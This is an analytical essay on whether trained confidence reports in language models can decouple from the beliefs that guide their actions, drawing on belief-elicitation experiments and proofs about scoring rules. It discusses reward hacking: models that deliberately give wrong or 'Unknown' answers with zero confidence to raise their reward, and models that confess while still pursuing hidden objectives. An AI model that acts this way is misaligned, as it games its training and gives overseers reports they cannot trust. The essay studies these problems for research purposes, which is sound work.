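# Can trained confidence reports drift apart from the beliefs that drive an AI's actions?

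## What it means for a confidence report and a belief to come apart

A confidence report is a language model's own statement of how likely it is to be right, such as "I am 80% sure" after an answer. Without specific training, models tend to state numbers that are too high, and several research groups now train them to do better, usually by scoring the stated number against whether the answer was right. This training grades the report, and may or may not also change whatever governs the model's actions. That matters in practice when the model works as an agent, which takes steps such as running code as well as answering questions.

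Suppose a coding agent finds a directory that looks unused. It says it is 60% sure that deleting the directory is safe, and then deletes it. A safe deletion saves someone a minute of tidying, while an unsafe one destroys a customer's records. If the gain counts as 1 and the loss as 99, deleting at 60% confidence has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 99 = −39, and it breaks even only at 99%.

One explanation is that the agent reports 60% but acts on a belief of about 99.5%, perhaps because its training rewarded modest numbers. Another is that the agent does believe 60% but didn't use that belief in its decision, because it has learned to delete stray directories at that point in a task. Or the agent may believe 60% and use it, but care less about the records than the person who chose the figures 1 and 99. If it gives the loss no more weight than the gain, any confidence above 50% is enough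 to go ahead.

A single action can't show whether an agent's beliefs or its preferences caused it, and problems with the two need different fixes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may want to avoid bothering the patient. Philosophers have long known about this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example that someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they mind getting wet. So a mismatch between an agent's reported confidence and its action is not by itself evidence that the report is false. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, consider a model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet is favourable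 at any probability above one in three, but dislike of risk could explain the refusal.

### Measuring confidence

Verbal confidence is the probability or level a model states in words or numbers when asked. Researchers calculate log-probability confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. For example, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ask a model whether a response is correct and take the probability of the token "yes". Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.

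Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that log-probabilities attach to tokens, which are bits of text, while a belief is about a proposition. This is a reason not to treat the log-probability figure as the real belief and the verbal figure as just talk.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it marks 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than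 a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

Take ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 2 | 3 |

The answers given at 90% confidence are 80% accurate and those given at 60% are 40% accurate, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, and the ECE is their average, 0.15. The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. If the model reported 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, the ECE would fall to zero and the AUROC would not change. If it reported 60% every time, the ECE would still be zero, because six of the ten answers are right, but the AUROC would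 drop to 0.5. A model can therefore have a perfect ECE with no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as long as it always reports its average accuracy.

This also happens outside toy examples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that under three methods of calibration training, ECE fell from about 24–26% to 8–14%, while AUROC fell from about 71–74% to 64–68%. Results also depend on whether confidence is measured from a model's words or its log-probabilities. Ma and colleagues measured one model both ways on five sets of mathematics problems, after training that rewarded only correctness. Its log-probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.749, while its verbal confidence gave 0.532, barely above guessing. The log-probabilities contained information about correctness that was missing from the verbal confidence.

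### Why the Brier score rewards the believed number

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring a stated probability whose expected score is best when the speaker states what they believe. The Brier score is the usual example: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the speaker believes p and states q, the expected penalty is

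p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only at q = p. Somebody who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.33 for stating 90%. (This assumes that nothing else at stake makes it pay to shade the number, which economists call hedging.)

For a person, the p in the formula is a belief, because the person works out the expected payment from what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model cannot actually receive a payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about one. Training makes low-penalty outputs more likely, and the penalties depend on actual outcomes, so for a model p is how often similar answers turn out right. Training therefore pulls the stated number towards that frequency, and it brings the number into line with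 a belief only if the model draws the number from that belief.

### What "belief" means here

On the behavioural account used here, a system has a belief, to some degree, if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom any system counts as a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder tested this idea by asking a model 16 questions about the same case, some about probabilities and others about decisions, and checking whether a single number inferred from some of the responses could predict the rest. The number predicted them well for highly capable models, but much less well for weaker ones.

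On a strict reading of this account, a belief is whatever predicts action, so something that plays no part in action isn't a belief. This rules out one explanation of the deletion, but there are two ways to keep it. The inferred belief may predict most of what the agent does but fail at this one step. Or a belief may be an internal representation that the model can use or leave unused, which is closer to Herrmann and Levinstein's view. They ask whether a model internally tags claims as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and uses those tags to determine its output.

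The standing objection is that models may have no belief-like states, because all they do is predict the next piece of text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. I think this reply shows only that a model could have belief-like states, and its proponents are open to the finding that models lack them.

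Other philosophers reach similar conclusions. Keeling and Street judged in 2024 that it was plausible that models have degrees of belief, but that the evidence was inconclusive. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but leave open whether they have stable dispositions to act. The objection is strongest for weaker models. If no single number predicts a model's choices, the question of whether its report matches its belief may have no answer. We can still ask whether the report predicts what the model does, which is a more useful question for anyone relying on an agent.

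### Matching the truth and matching the action

Imagine two agents, each facing 100 possible deletions with the same stakes every time.

The first agent states 60% before each one, and 60 of the 100 would be safe, so its ECE is zero. But it goes ahead with only those 60 and leaves the other 40 alone. Something in the agent distinguished the safe cases from the unsafe ones, and the stated number did not reflect that difference. Different values cannot explain why it acted in some cases and not others, because the stakes and the stated number were the same in all of them.

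The second agent states 95% confidence that each of 80 deletions is safe, and 50% for each of the other 20. It carries out the 80 and skips the 20. That is the right choice given its stated confidence if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, because a deletion is then worthwhile only above about 91% confidence. Only 50 of the 80 turn out to be safe, so the agent is badly overconfident, but its report is still a good guide to what it will do.

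Yamin and colleagues make the same distinction between a decision maker who holds miscalibrated beliefs in good faith and a model whose stated probabilities do not reflect what governs its decisions. When they recalibrated models' reports after the fact, the models' actions still carried information about the outcome that the reports lacked.

Another reason accuracy is weak evidence of a link to action is that a system with no access to the model's internal state can also be accurate. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, and it was right 77.6% of the time. An unrelated model, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 78.2% on the same task. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) used a much cruder classifier that counts surface features, such as "maybe" and "wait", in the model's reasoning about its confidence. This classifier matched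 or beat the model's own sampled confidence on three of six benchmarks.

### Ways to supervise a report

Decoupling here means that a confidence report can change or stay accurate without a matching change in what guides the model's actions. Developers can train these reports in several ways, and the risk of decoupling depends on the method.

- One summed reward for the answer and the number together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty. The worry is that a model can raise the total by changing its answers as well as its numbers, and the total does not reveal which it did. The point for correctness has to stay in: as *CALIBER* (2026) notes, a reward for calibration alone pays well for wrong answers with low confidence.

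- A loss on the confidence tokens only. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probabilities the model gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100 and apply a Brier penalty to that whole distribution. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, and leaves correctness to the ordinary reward. Here the model could learn to produce a good number that no other part of its processing uses.

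- Separate credit for answer and report. Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for closeness to a measured success rate, and block each signal from the other's tokens. They do this because they find that the two aims conflict in an overconfident model. They call the method "decoupled", which refers to the training signals and does not by itself mean that report and action have separated. Still, the separation that protects accuracy gives the two parts no direct incentive to agree.

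- A second model that supplies the number. Damani and colleagues trained such classifiers for comparison with their own method. The number may be excellent, but it describes the first model from outside and need not correspond to anything the first model uses.

- A later turn in which the model reports on what it did. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained a model to admit factual errors when asked. It became much readier to disclose hidden objectives, with no significant change in how often it carried them out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a version that trains only the last, honest turn and leaves the dishonest one before it untrained. A model could learn from either to confess and carry on.

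None of the methods for scoring a confidence report checks it against the model's later decisions. Whether reports and decisions stay consistent therefore depends on whether they use the same signal inside the model. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers limited evidence about how the reports are produced. Its measurements are consistent with an uncertainty signal that exists before calibration training, with the training mostly sharpening a late step that turns the signal into words. If decisions already use that signal, better reports would match the model's actions more closely. If they don't, the same training could make the reports accurate without changing how the model acts.

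## What experiments on people show about paying for stated beliefs

Economists cannot separate people's beliefs from their preferences by looking at choices alone, so they also ask people what they believe. They usually pay for accurate answers, often using a version of the Brier score called the quadratic scoring rule. The evidence on whether payment improves the answers is mixed. In their survey *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, Schotter and Trevino (2013) report that Gächter and Renner got more accurate beliefs by paying for them. However, Offerman and Sonnemans found that people paid a flat fee put in as much effort and predicted as well as people paid for accuracy.

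### How payment invites hedging

Experimenters usually pay the same people for their choices as well, and the two payments can interact. Suppose someone thinks A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. They choose A or B, and then guess which is right. A correct choice and a correct guess each pay 10. Suppose also that the person is averse to risk and values an amount of money at its square root.

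| | Pay if A is right | Pay if B is right | Average pay | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A, guess A | 20 | 0 | 12 | 2.68 |
| Choose A, guess B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 |

Guessing B is a false report, but it guarantees 10, and this person prefers the guarantee. With this utility function, hedging is better for anyone who is less than about 71% confident in the more likely option.

Now suppose a coin toss decides which of the two tasks pays. Choosing A and guessing A wins 10 with probability 0.6 on either task, so the average utility is 0.6 × 3.16 = 1.90. Choosing A and guessing B wins with probability 0.6 if the choice counts and 0.4 if the guess counts, which is 0.5 overall and gives an average utility of 1.58. The honest guess is now better, because a win on one task can no longer make up for a loss on the other. In this example the coin toss satisfies a no-hedging condition,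 which means that distorting the action or the stated belief never raises average utility.

Hedging can distort the action as well as the report. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) describes a person who must decide whether to trust a stranger with money. If the person is also paid for correctly guessing that the stranger will cheat, they may take a risk they would otherwise have refused. Neither the choice nor the guess then shows what the person believes.

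### Whether people take the opportunity

Blanco and colleagues tested this on 282 students in London and Copenhagen, across nine treatments. They compared groups that earned money for both tasks with groups that earned money for one task picked at random.

The London experiment used a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first player can end the game, which gives each player 10, or cooperate. If the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate too, for 14 each, or defect and take 17, leaving the first with 7. A first player who cares only about average earnings should cooperate if the chance that the second player will cooperate is at least 3/7. Each participant chose as second player, guessed how many of the nine others in the room had cooperated in that role, and then chose as first player. Someone who wanted to hedge could cooperate as first player and understate how many others had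 cooperated as second player.

Nobody appeared to hedge between the two tasks. Sixteen of the 30 people paid for both tasks cooperated as first player, compared with 17 of the 30 paid for one. The cooperators' average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18 out of nine, respectively. No one mentioned hedging between the tasks in a questionnaire afterwards. However, eight of the 30 people paid for both said they had stated a less extreme guess than they believed, to reduce their risk within the guessing task. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The incentive to hedge was also weak, because hedging was worthwhile only for people whose beliefs fell in a narrow range.

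The Copenhagen experiment made the opportunity to hedge much easier to see. Two players each picked X or Y and earned nothing if they picked the same letter. If they differed, the one who picked X got 16 and the one who picked Y got 14. They also guessed the other player's letter on a ten-step scale. The most confident guess paid 15 if right and nothing if wrong, while the least confident paid 7 if right and 4 if wrong. This scale rewards exaggeration, and Blanco and colleagues chose it because it makes hedging easier to detect. Someone who picks X and guesses "strongly X" is sure to earn at least 15, because the guess pays 15 if the other player picks X and the choice pays 16 if the other player picks Y.

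Of the 40 people paid for both tasks, 13 (32.5%) made this combination of choices or its mirror image with Y. Of the 74 people paid for one task at random, 12 (16.2%) did. The difference is borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.058 on one standard test and 0.048 on a more powerful one. Some of these choices may not be hedges, since a person who thinks X is only slightly more likely than Y would maximise average earnings by making the same choices.

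The written explanations are stronger evidence. Fifteen of the 40 people paid for both tasks described the hedging opportunity, compared with two of the other 74. Eleven of the 13 apparent hedgers described it.

Some participants spotted the hedge, expected others to use it, and picked Y with a confident guess of X, which would earn them 29 if they were right. They did not hedge, but the payment for beliefs still changed how they played. In the groups paid for only one task, chosen at random, four people still made hedge-like choices because they wanted to be right on exactly one task, which guaranteed them a 50% chance of some money. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these people disliked relying on a probability they were unsure of.

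The other four treatments, with 108 people, varied the guessing task. When people could name only a letter and not how confident they were, hedge-like choices were about equally common under both payment schemes, although participants again explained the hedge in writing. Adding a safe guess made hedging almost disappear, even though hedging was the better option on standard assumptions about risk. People seem to have stopped looking for ways to avoid risk once they found an easy one.

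In another test, described by Schotter and Trevino, Armantier and Treich asked participants for the probabilities of 30 events and let some of them also divide money between a safe and a risky asset. This chance to hedge changed the probabilities they reported, but by less than theory predicted. So people do hedge, but mainly when the opportunity is obvious.

### Stakes and attitudes to risk

Paying for one task at random removes a stake the experimenter created, but people can also have stakes of their own. Blanco and colleagues repeat the economist Edi Karni's example of a surgeon who must state how likely an operation is to succeed and whose reputation depends on the result.

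*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) analyses this problem using a "no-stakes condition", meaning that the person has nothing else to gain or lose from the event. In one lottery procedure it studies, the experimenter finds the probability r at which a person is indifferent between a ticket that pays 10 if A happens and a ticket that pays 10 with probability r. If the person has no other stake in A, r equals their probability for A, whatever their attitude to risk.

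An outside stake breaks this. For example, suppose the person with square-root utility and a 60% belief in A will also receive 100 from elsewhere if A happens, and nothing otherwise. An extra 10 then adds only 0.49 to their utility if A happens, because they already have 100, but 3.16 if A does not happen.

- The ticket on A pays only when they are already rich, so it is worth 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.29.
- The other ticket is worth r × (0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 3.16) = 1.56r.

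The two are equal at r = 0.19, so a person who believes 60% gives the same answer as someone with no outside stake who believes 19%.

According to Blanco and colleagues, Karni and Safra (1995) showed that truthful elicitation of beliefs is impossible in theory when people have a stake in the event. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) offers an experimental design that allows people's preferences to depend on which event occurs, but requires those preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

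Even without outside stakes, ordinary money payments fail if the experimenter does not know how people feel about risk. Suppose a person states a probability q and is paid by the Brier score, earning 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about the expected payment should state what they believe. A person with square-root utility who believes 80% does best by stating about 74%, because a less extreme number narrows the gap between the two possible payments.

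Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove in *Eliciting probabilities, means, medians, variances and covariances without assuming risk neutrality* that no fixed schedule of money payments avoids this problem for every attitude to risk. They explain that the experimenter has two unknowns, the person's probability and utility function, but only one observed outcome to base the payment on.

The remedy is to pay people in chances of winning a prize. The same formula sets the probability of winning, so a person who states 80% wins with probability 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The person gets either the prize or nothing, so how they value amounts in between no longer matters. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing should want the highest chance of winning it, which they get by stating their true belief.

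The evidence is mixed on whether people respond to lottery payments as the theory predicts. In an experiment that Schotter and Trevino describe, Hossain and Okui told participants how many balls of each colour an urn contained and asked for the probability of drawing a given colour. Answers were closer to the true probabilities when the payment was a chance of a prize than when it was money, especially among risk-averse people. But Schlag and van der Weele cite work by Selten and colleagues that casts doubt on whether lottery payments make people act as if they were indifferent to risk.

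A 2022 experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found a different weakness in the rule that pays in chances of a prize. According to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025), people reported more accurate beliefs when experimenters told them that honesty would maximise their expected payment than when experimenters described the payments explicitly. A scheme that rewards honesty in theory can therefore still distort reports once people see its details.

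### When a reward for confidence changes the answer

Paying for one task at random has another limit, unrelated to risk. Someone answering a multiple-choice question might think their best answer has a 40% chance of being right and know that another option is wrong. They also earn a Brier-type payment for stating how likely the answer they choose is to be right.

If someone gives their best answer and honestly states 40% confidence, the payment for the stated confidence averages 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76 of its maximum. If they deliberately give a wrong answer and state 0%, they collect the full amount. They lose a 40% chance of the reward for being correct, but their average confidence payment rises by 0.24 of its maximum, so answering wrongly is worthwhile if the maximum confidence payment is more than about 1.7 times the reward for a correct answer. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two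 payments to make halves both sides of this comparison, so the incentive to answer wrongly remains.

The stated confidence is perfectly honest in this case. It is the answer that has changed.

Pęski and Stewart ask which questions an experimenter can reward without this side effect. They require that, whatever a person believes, the best strategy is to take the action that would have been best without the reward and then answer the question truthfully. A different payment rule meets this requirement for the multiple-choice question above. The person states a confidence r, and the experimenter draws a random number z between 0 and 1.

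- If r is at least z, the person wins a prize if their answer is correct.
- If r is below z, the person wins the same prize with probability z.

This is a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which economists also use to find out what people would pay for something. If a person's true confidence is q, they win the prize with probability (1 + q²)/2 when they report it honestly. This probability rises with q, so they do best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the example, the person now wins with probability 0.58 if they give the best answer and 0.5 if they give the deliberately wrong one.

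The general condition depends on how the question relates to the payoff from the action. Write u(a, θ) for the payoff from action a when the true state of the world is θ, and X(a, θ) for the quantity whose expected value the experimenter wants to know. Pęski and Stewart show that a reward without distortion exists if

X(a, θ) = γ(a)[u(a, θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a), with γ(a) not zero.

The term d(θ) does not depend on the action, so it cannot change which action is best. The terms γ(a) and κ(a) only rescale the answer. A question about the world that does not mention the action also works, such as whether anyone uses the directory the coding agent wants to delete.

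It is therefore always safe to reward answers to "How much do you expect to lose compared with the best possible choice?" Rewarding answers to "How likely is your choice to be the best one?" is not safe in general, though it works for a multiple-choice question with a fixed reward because the payoff is proportional to whether the answer is correct. When some mistakes reduce the payoff more than others, the action most likely to be right can differ from the one with the highest expected payoff.

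On a test with several questions, paying people for a stated belief about their score can change their answers, even when the question about that belief sounds reasonable. In an example from Pęski and Stewart, a test asks the same question four times, with the same four options. Someone who is 40% sure of one option should give it every time, for an average score of 1.6. But if the experimenter rewards a high stated chance of scoring above zero, the person can give four different answers, score exactly 1, and state 100%. The experimenter can safely ask how much better someone expects to do on the second half of a test than on the first, if the payment for this belief is small enough compared with the payment for correct answers.

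Published experiments have had this problem. In a well-known study of gender and competition by Niederle and Vesterlund, participants did arithmetic in groups of four and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their rank. In one treatment, only the top scorer in each group earned money for the arithmetic. Pęski and Stewart point out that someone who expected to lose could do badly on purpose, guess last place, and make the bonus more likely. This incentive does not establish that any participant underperformed on purpose.

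### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

Experimenters often test whether a person's choice is a best response to their stated belief, meaning the choice that would earn the most on average if that belief were right. The table gives the share of choices that passed. The results come from Schotter and Trevino's survey, except for the figures from Blanco and colleagues. The last column shows how often random choices would pass if exactly one option were best.

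| Experiment | Game | Best responses | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter (2002) | Two options each, played 60 times | 75% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel (2009) | Three options each, one player's gain is the other's loss | 69.4% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel (2009) | Three options each, total payoff varies | 64.9% | 33% |
| Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012) | Three options each, total payoff varies | 63% | 33% |
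| Manski and Neri (2013) | Two options each, hide and seek | 89% | 50% |
| Blanco and colleagues, both tasks paid | Prisoner's dilemma, first player | 90% | 50% |
| Blanco and colleagues, one task paid | Prisoner's dilemma, first player | 77% | 50% |

People clearly use something close to their stated beliefs when they act. Rey-Biel's figures are lower than Nyarko and Schotter's, but about as impressive after accounting for the number of options. Actions also match stated beliefs more often when people are confident. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksman found a match rate of just over 62% overall, and 70–85% when people gave one of their opponent's actions a probability above 85%. When a belief is close to the point where two options are equally good, a small error in the stated number can cause a mismatch.

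Nyarko and Schotter also compared stated beliefs with beliefs calculated from an opponent's past moves. Participants' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs almost twice as often as to the calculated ones. But Rutström and Wilcox, using a different game and a more flexible model of learning, found that beliefs inferred from past play predicted choices better than stated beliefs did.

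The strongest evidence of a gap comes from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. Their participants played 14 games once each, with three options per player and no feedback until the end. They also stated beliefs about their opponents under a quadratic scoring rule. The researchers assumed that people respond to incentives with some error, and estimated beliefs once from the choices and once from the reports. When they tested whether the two sets were the same, they found differences in most of the games. The survey gives no best-response rate for this experiment, so the table leaves it out.

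This result resembles the decoupling that might arise in a model, but it has other possible explanations. The two estimates depend on the assumed pattern of errors, and a wrong assumption could create a difference between them. People may also have aims that the payoffs leave out. In another experiment in the survey, by Hyndman and colleagues, some players repeatedly chose an action that was not a best response to their current beliefs, in order to teach their partner to expect it. These players could have reported their beliefs honestly while acting this way.

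There is also some evidence from outside games. Armantier and colleagues asked members of an online survey panel to forecast inflation, then later had them choose between an investment with a fixed return and one whose return depended on inflation. The forecasts and choices were highly correlated. People whose forecasts changed between surveys also tended to adjust their investments, in the direction and by the amount that expected utility theory predicts. Such joint changes are better evidence of a link between stated beliefs and actions than a single matching choice.

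### Whether asking for a belief changes behaviour

Asking people to state a belief could itself produce a good match between belief and action, if it leads them to think harder or to act consistently with what they have just said. Three of the experiments in Schotter and Trevino's survey found no such effect. Nyarko and Schotter saw no difference between groups that stated beliefs and groups that did not. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, and separately Ivanov, found that people played much the same way whether they stated their beliefs before, during or after the games.

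Results are less consistent in experiments where people contribute to a shared fund. Croson found that asking participants for their beliefs reduced contributions, Gächter and Renner found that it increased them, and Wilcox and Feltovich found no significant effect. The experiments differed in group size, returns and how they asked for beliefs, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

Paying people for their stated beliefs may affect their behavior more than merely asking for those beliefs. Rutström and Wilcox used a game in which one player could win 19 from one outcome and at most 1 from any other. That player behaved differently when paid for stated beliefs under a quadratic scoring rule, but not when asked for them without payment. Players who stated no beliefs took about 20 rounds to reach the pattern of play that those paid for their beliefs showed at the start.

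Schotter and Trevino conclude that elicitation mostly speeds up learning that would have happened anyway. That fits Croson's experiment, where the difference had almost vanished by the end, but not Gächter and Renner's, where the effect grew over ten rounds.

### What carries over to trained models

The risk-averse hedge mostly does not carry over to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward and generally aims for the highest average. A 60% chance of 20 averages 12, which is more than a sure 10, so the honest guess already earns more on average than the hedge. Rewarding one of two outputs at random would not change their relative weights, so it would not remove any existing distortion.

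The deliberately wrong answer is a more serious concern because it raises the average reward, so even a model that is not averse to risk would benefit from giving it. The same incentive can arise whenever developers reward both an answer and a report about that answer, for example by adding a point for correctness to a Brier penalty. Whether it does depends on the scoring rule and the relative size of the two rewards. If human raters also favour answers that sound certain, the model can gain by overstating its confidence, and the scoring rule does not account for that gain.

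The larger difference is that training changes the model itself. The proofs about people start with a person who already has a belief and preferences, and derive what that person should say and do. An experimenter's payments can tempt someone to misreport a belief, but a 45-minute session is unlikely to give them a second belief that they use only for reports. Training can alter the information behind a model's report, the information behind its action, or both, so there is no fixed belief for the proof to start from.

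In the experiments in the table, between 10% and 37% of choices did not fit the person's own stated belief, even though nobody had trained those people's reports separately from their actions. Occasional mismatches in a model are therefore weak evidence that confidence training caused its reports to drift from the beliefs that drive its actions. Comparing the same model before and after training, to see whether mismatches become more common, would be more informative.

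## What the training reward for answers and confidence guarantees

Researchers who train models to state their confidence also have proofs that honest reporting pays. These proofs compare the average reward of different outputs, so they apply whether or not the model has a belief. A central one covers the reward that Damani and colleagues use in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

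R = v − (q − v)²,

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one loses q². At 90% confidence, that is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At zero confidence, both earn nothing.

### The proof

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The part in brackets is the expected Brier penalty, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting it from p leaves

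p² − (q − p)².

The stated confidence appears only in the second term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise. Honest confidence therefore earns the most for any answer, even a bad one. A model that reports honestly earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, with honest confidence, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it never does better than a real attempt reported honestly.

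The theorem identifies the outputs that earn the most reward, but doesn't establish that training will find them. It also leaves open what p refers to. Damani and colleagues note that once the model has written its answer, that answer is right or wrong, so the objective probability that it is correct is 1 or 0. A probability in between makes sense only for a predictor with limited information or computing power. "Honest" here means honest given the information the confidence report is based on, and the theorem doesn't specify what that information is.

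### How much weight the confidence score can carry

Suppose a developer multiplies the Brier penalty by k. Honest confidence still earns the highest average reward for any given answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, that reward is p − kp(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, an answer with less than a 50% chance of being right earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

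The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the developer uses it in place of the Brier penalty and keeps the 1 point for correctness, an honest model's average reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 65%.

The table gives the average reward for honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

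| Chance the answer is right | RLCR | Double-weight Brier | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With double weight, the reward falls as p rises to 25%. If a model could choose only between an answer with a 10% chance of being correct and one with a 25% chance, it would earn more on average from the 10% answer.

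Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this problem confidence reward hacking. Some models they trained with such rewards answered "Unknown" with zero confidence instead of attempting the question.

Damani and colleagues derive a general limit on the weight. Let S(q, v) be the penalty from any proper scoring rule and λ the reward for a right answer. An honest model averages

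W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

The slope of W has two parts. One comes from the changing chance of being right, and the other from the changing number. The second part is zero, because under a proper rule the honest number is already at the bottom of the penalty curve. That leaves

W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

Better answers never earn less if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p. (The published proof has sign slips in this step, but the condition is correct.)

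For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is largest at p = 0, where it equals 1. The Brier penalty can therefore have at most the same weight as the reward for correctness, and RLCR weights the two equally. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without bound as p approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is large enough. A developer can avoid this problem by ruling out extreme reports. Tan and colleagues show that dividing the logarithmic penalty by ln 202, about 5.3, makes it safe for probabilities above 1/203, and they suggest keeping reports between 1/203 and 202/203.

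A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove this for a wider class of rewards, in which the bonus for correctness can depend on the stated confidence. Double weight fails this requirement at zero confidence, where a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

### Where the distortion comes from

This distortion arises because the model chooses the answer, and so chooses the event its confidence is about. A model can improve its Brier score by deliberately answering wrongly, since it can then predict the result perfectly, whereas a weather forecaster can't make the weather more predictable. Unlike hedging by people, the distortion doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

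Forecasters face the same temptation when their forecasts determine what happens. Suppose an adviser thinks plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B a 10% chance. The client will carry out whichever plan the adviser rates higher, then grade the forecast for that plan with the Brier score. If the adviser reports honestly, the client chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.24. If the adviser rates A at 5% and B at 10%, the client chooses B and never grades the false forecast for A, so the expected penalty is only 0.09.

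*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates Othman and Sandholm's (2010) general result that no symmetric scoring rule removes this problem when the client always picks the plan that looks best. A symmetric rule treats a 90% forecast of success and a 90% forecast of failure alike. RLCR breaks this symmetry by adding a point for a right answer. If the adviser also earned 1 point for a successful plan, honest advice would earn an average of 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies the general version of this problem, in which an expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. In RLCR, the answer is the recommendation.

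All this assumes that training maximises average reward, but Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, does not quite do that. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward. In its standard form, it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division makes forecasts overconfident even under a proper scoring rule.

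Suppose a model is forecasting an event and its reports cluster closely around 80%. Under the Brier score, raising the report by one percentage point gains about 0.004 if the event happens and loses about 0.016 if it doesn't. The two balance if the event has an 80% chance, as they should. But the rewards for the group of reports are also four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the gain and the loss become equal when the algorithm divides by that spread. The algorithm then pushes the report up whenever the event is more likely than not, however high the report already is.

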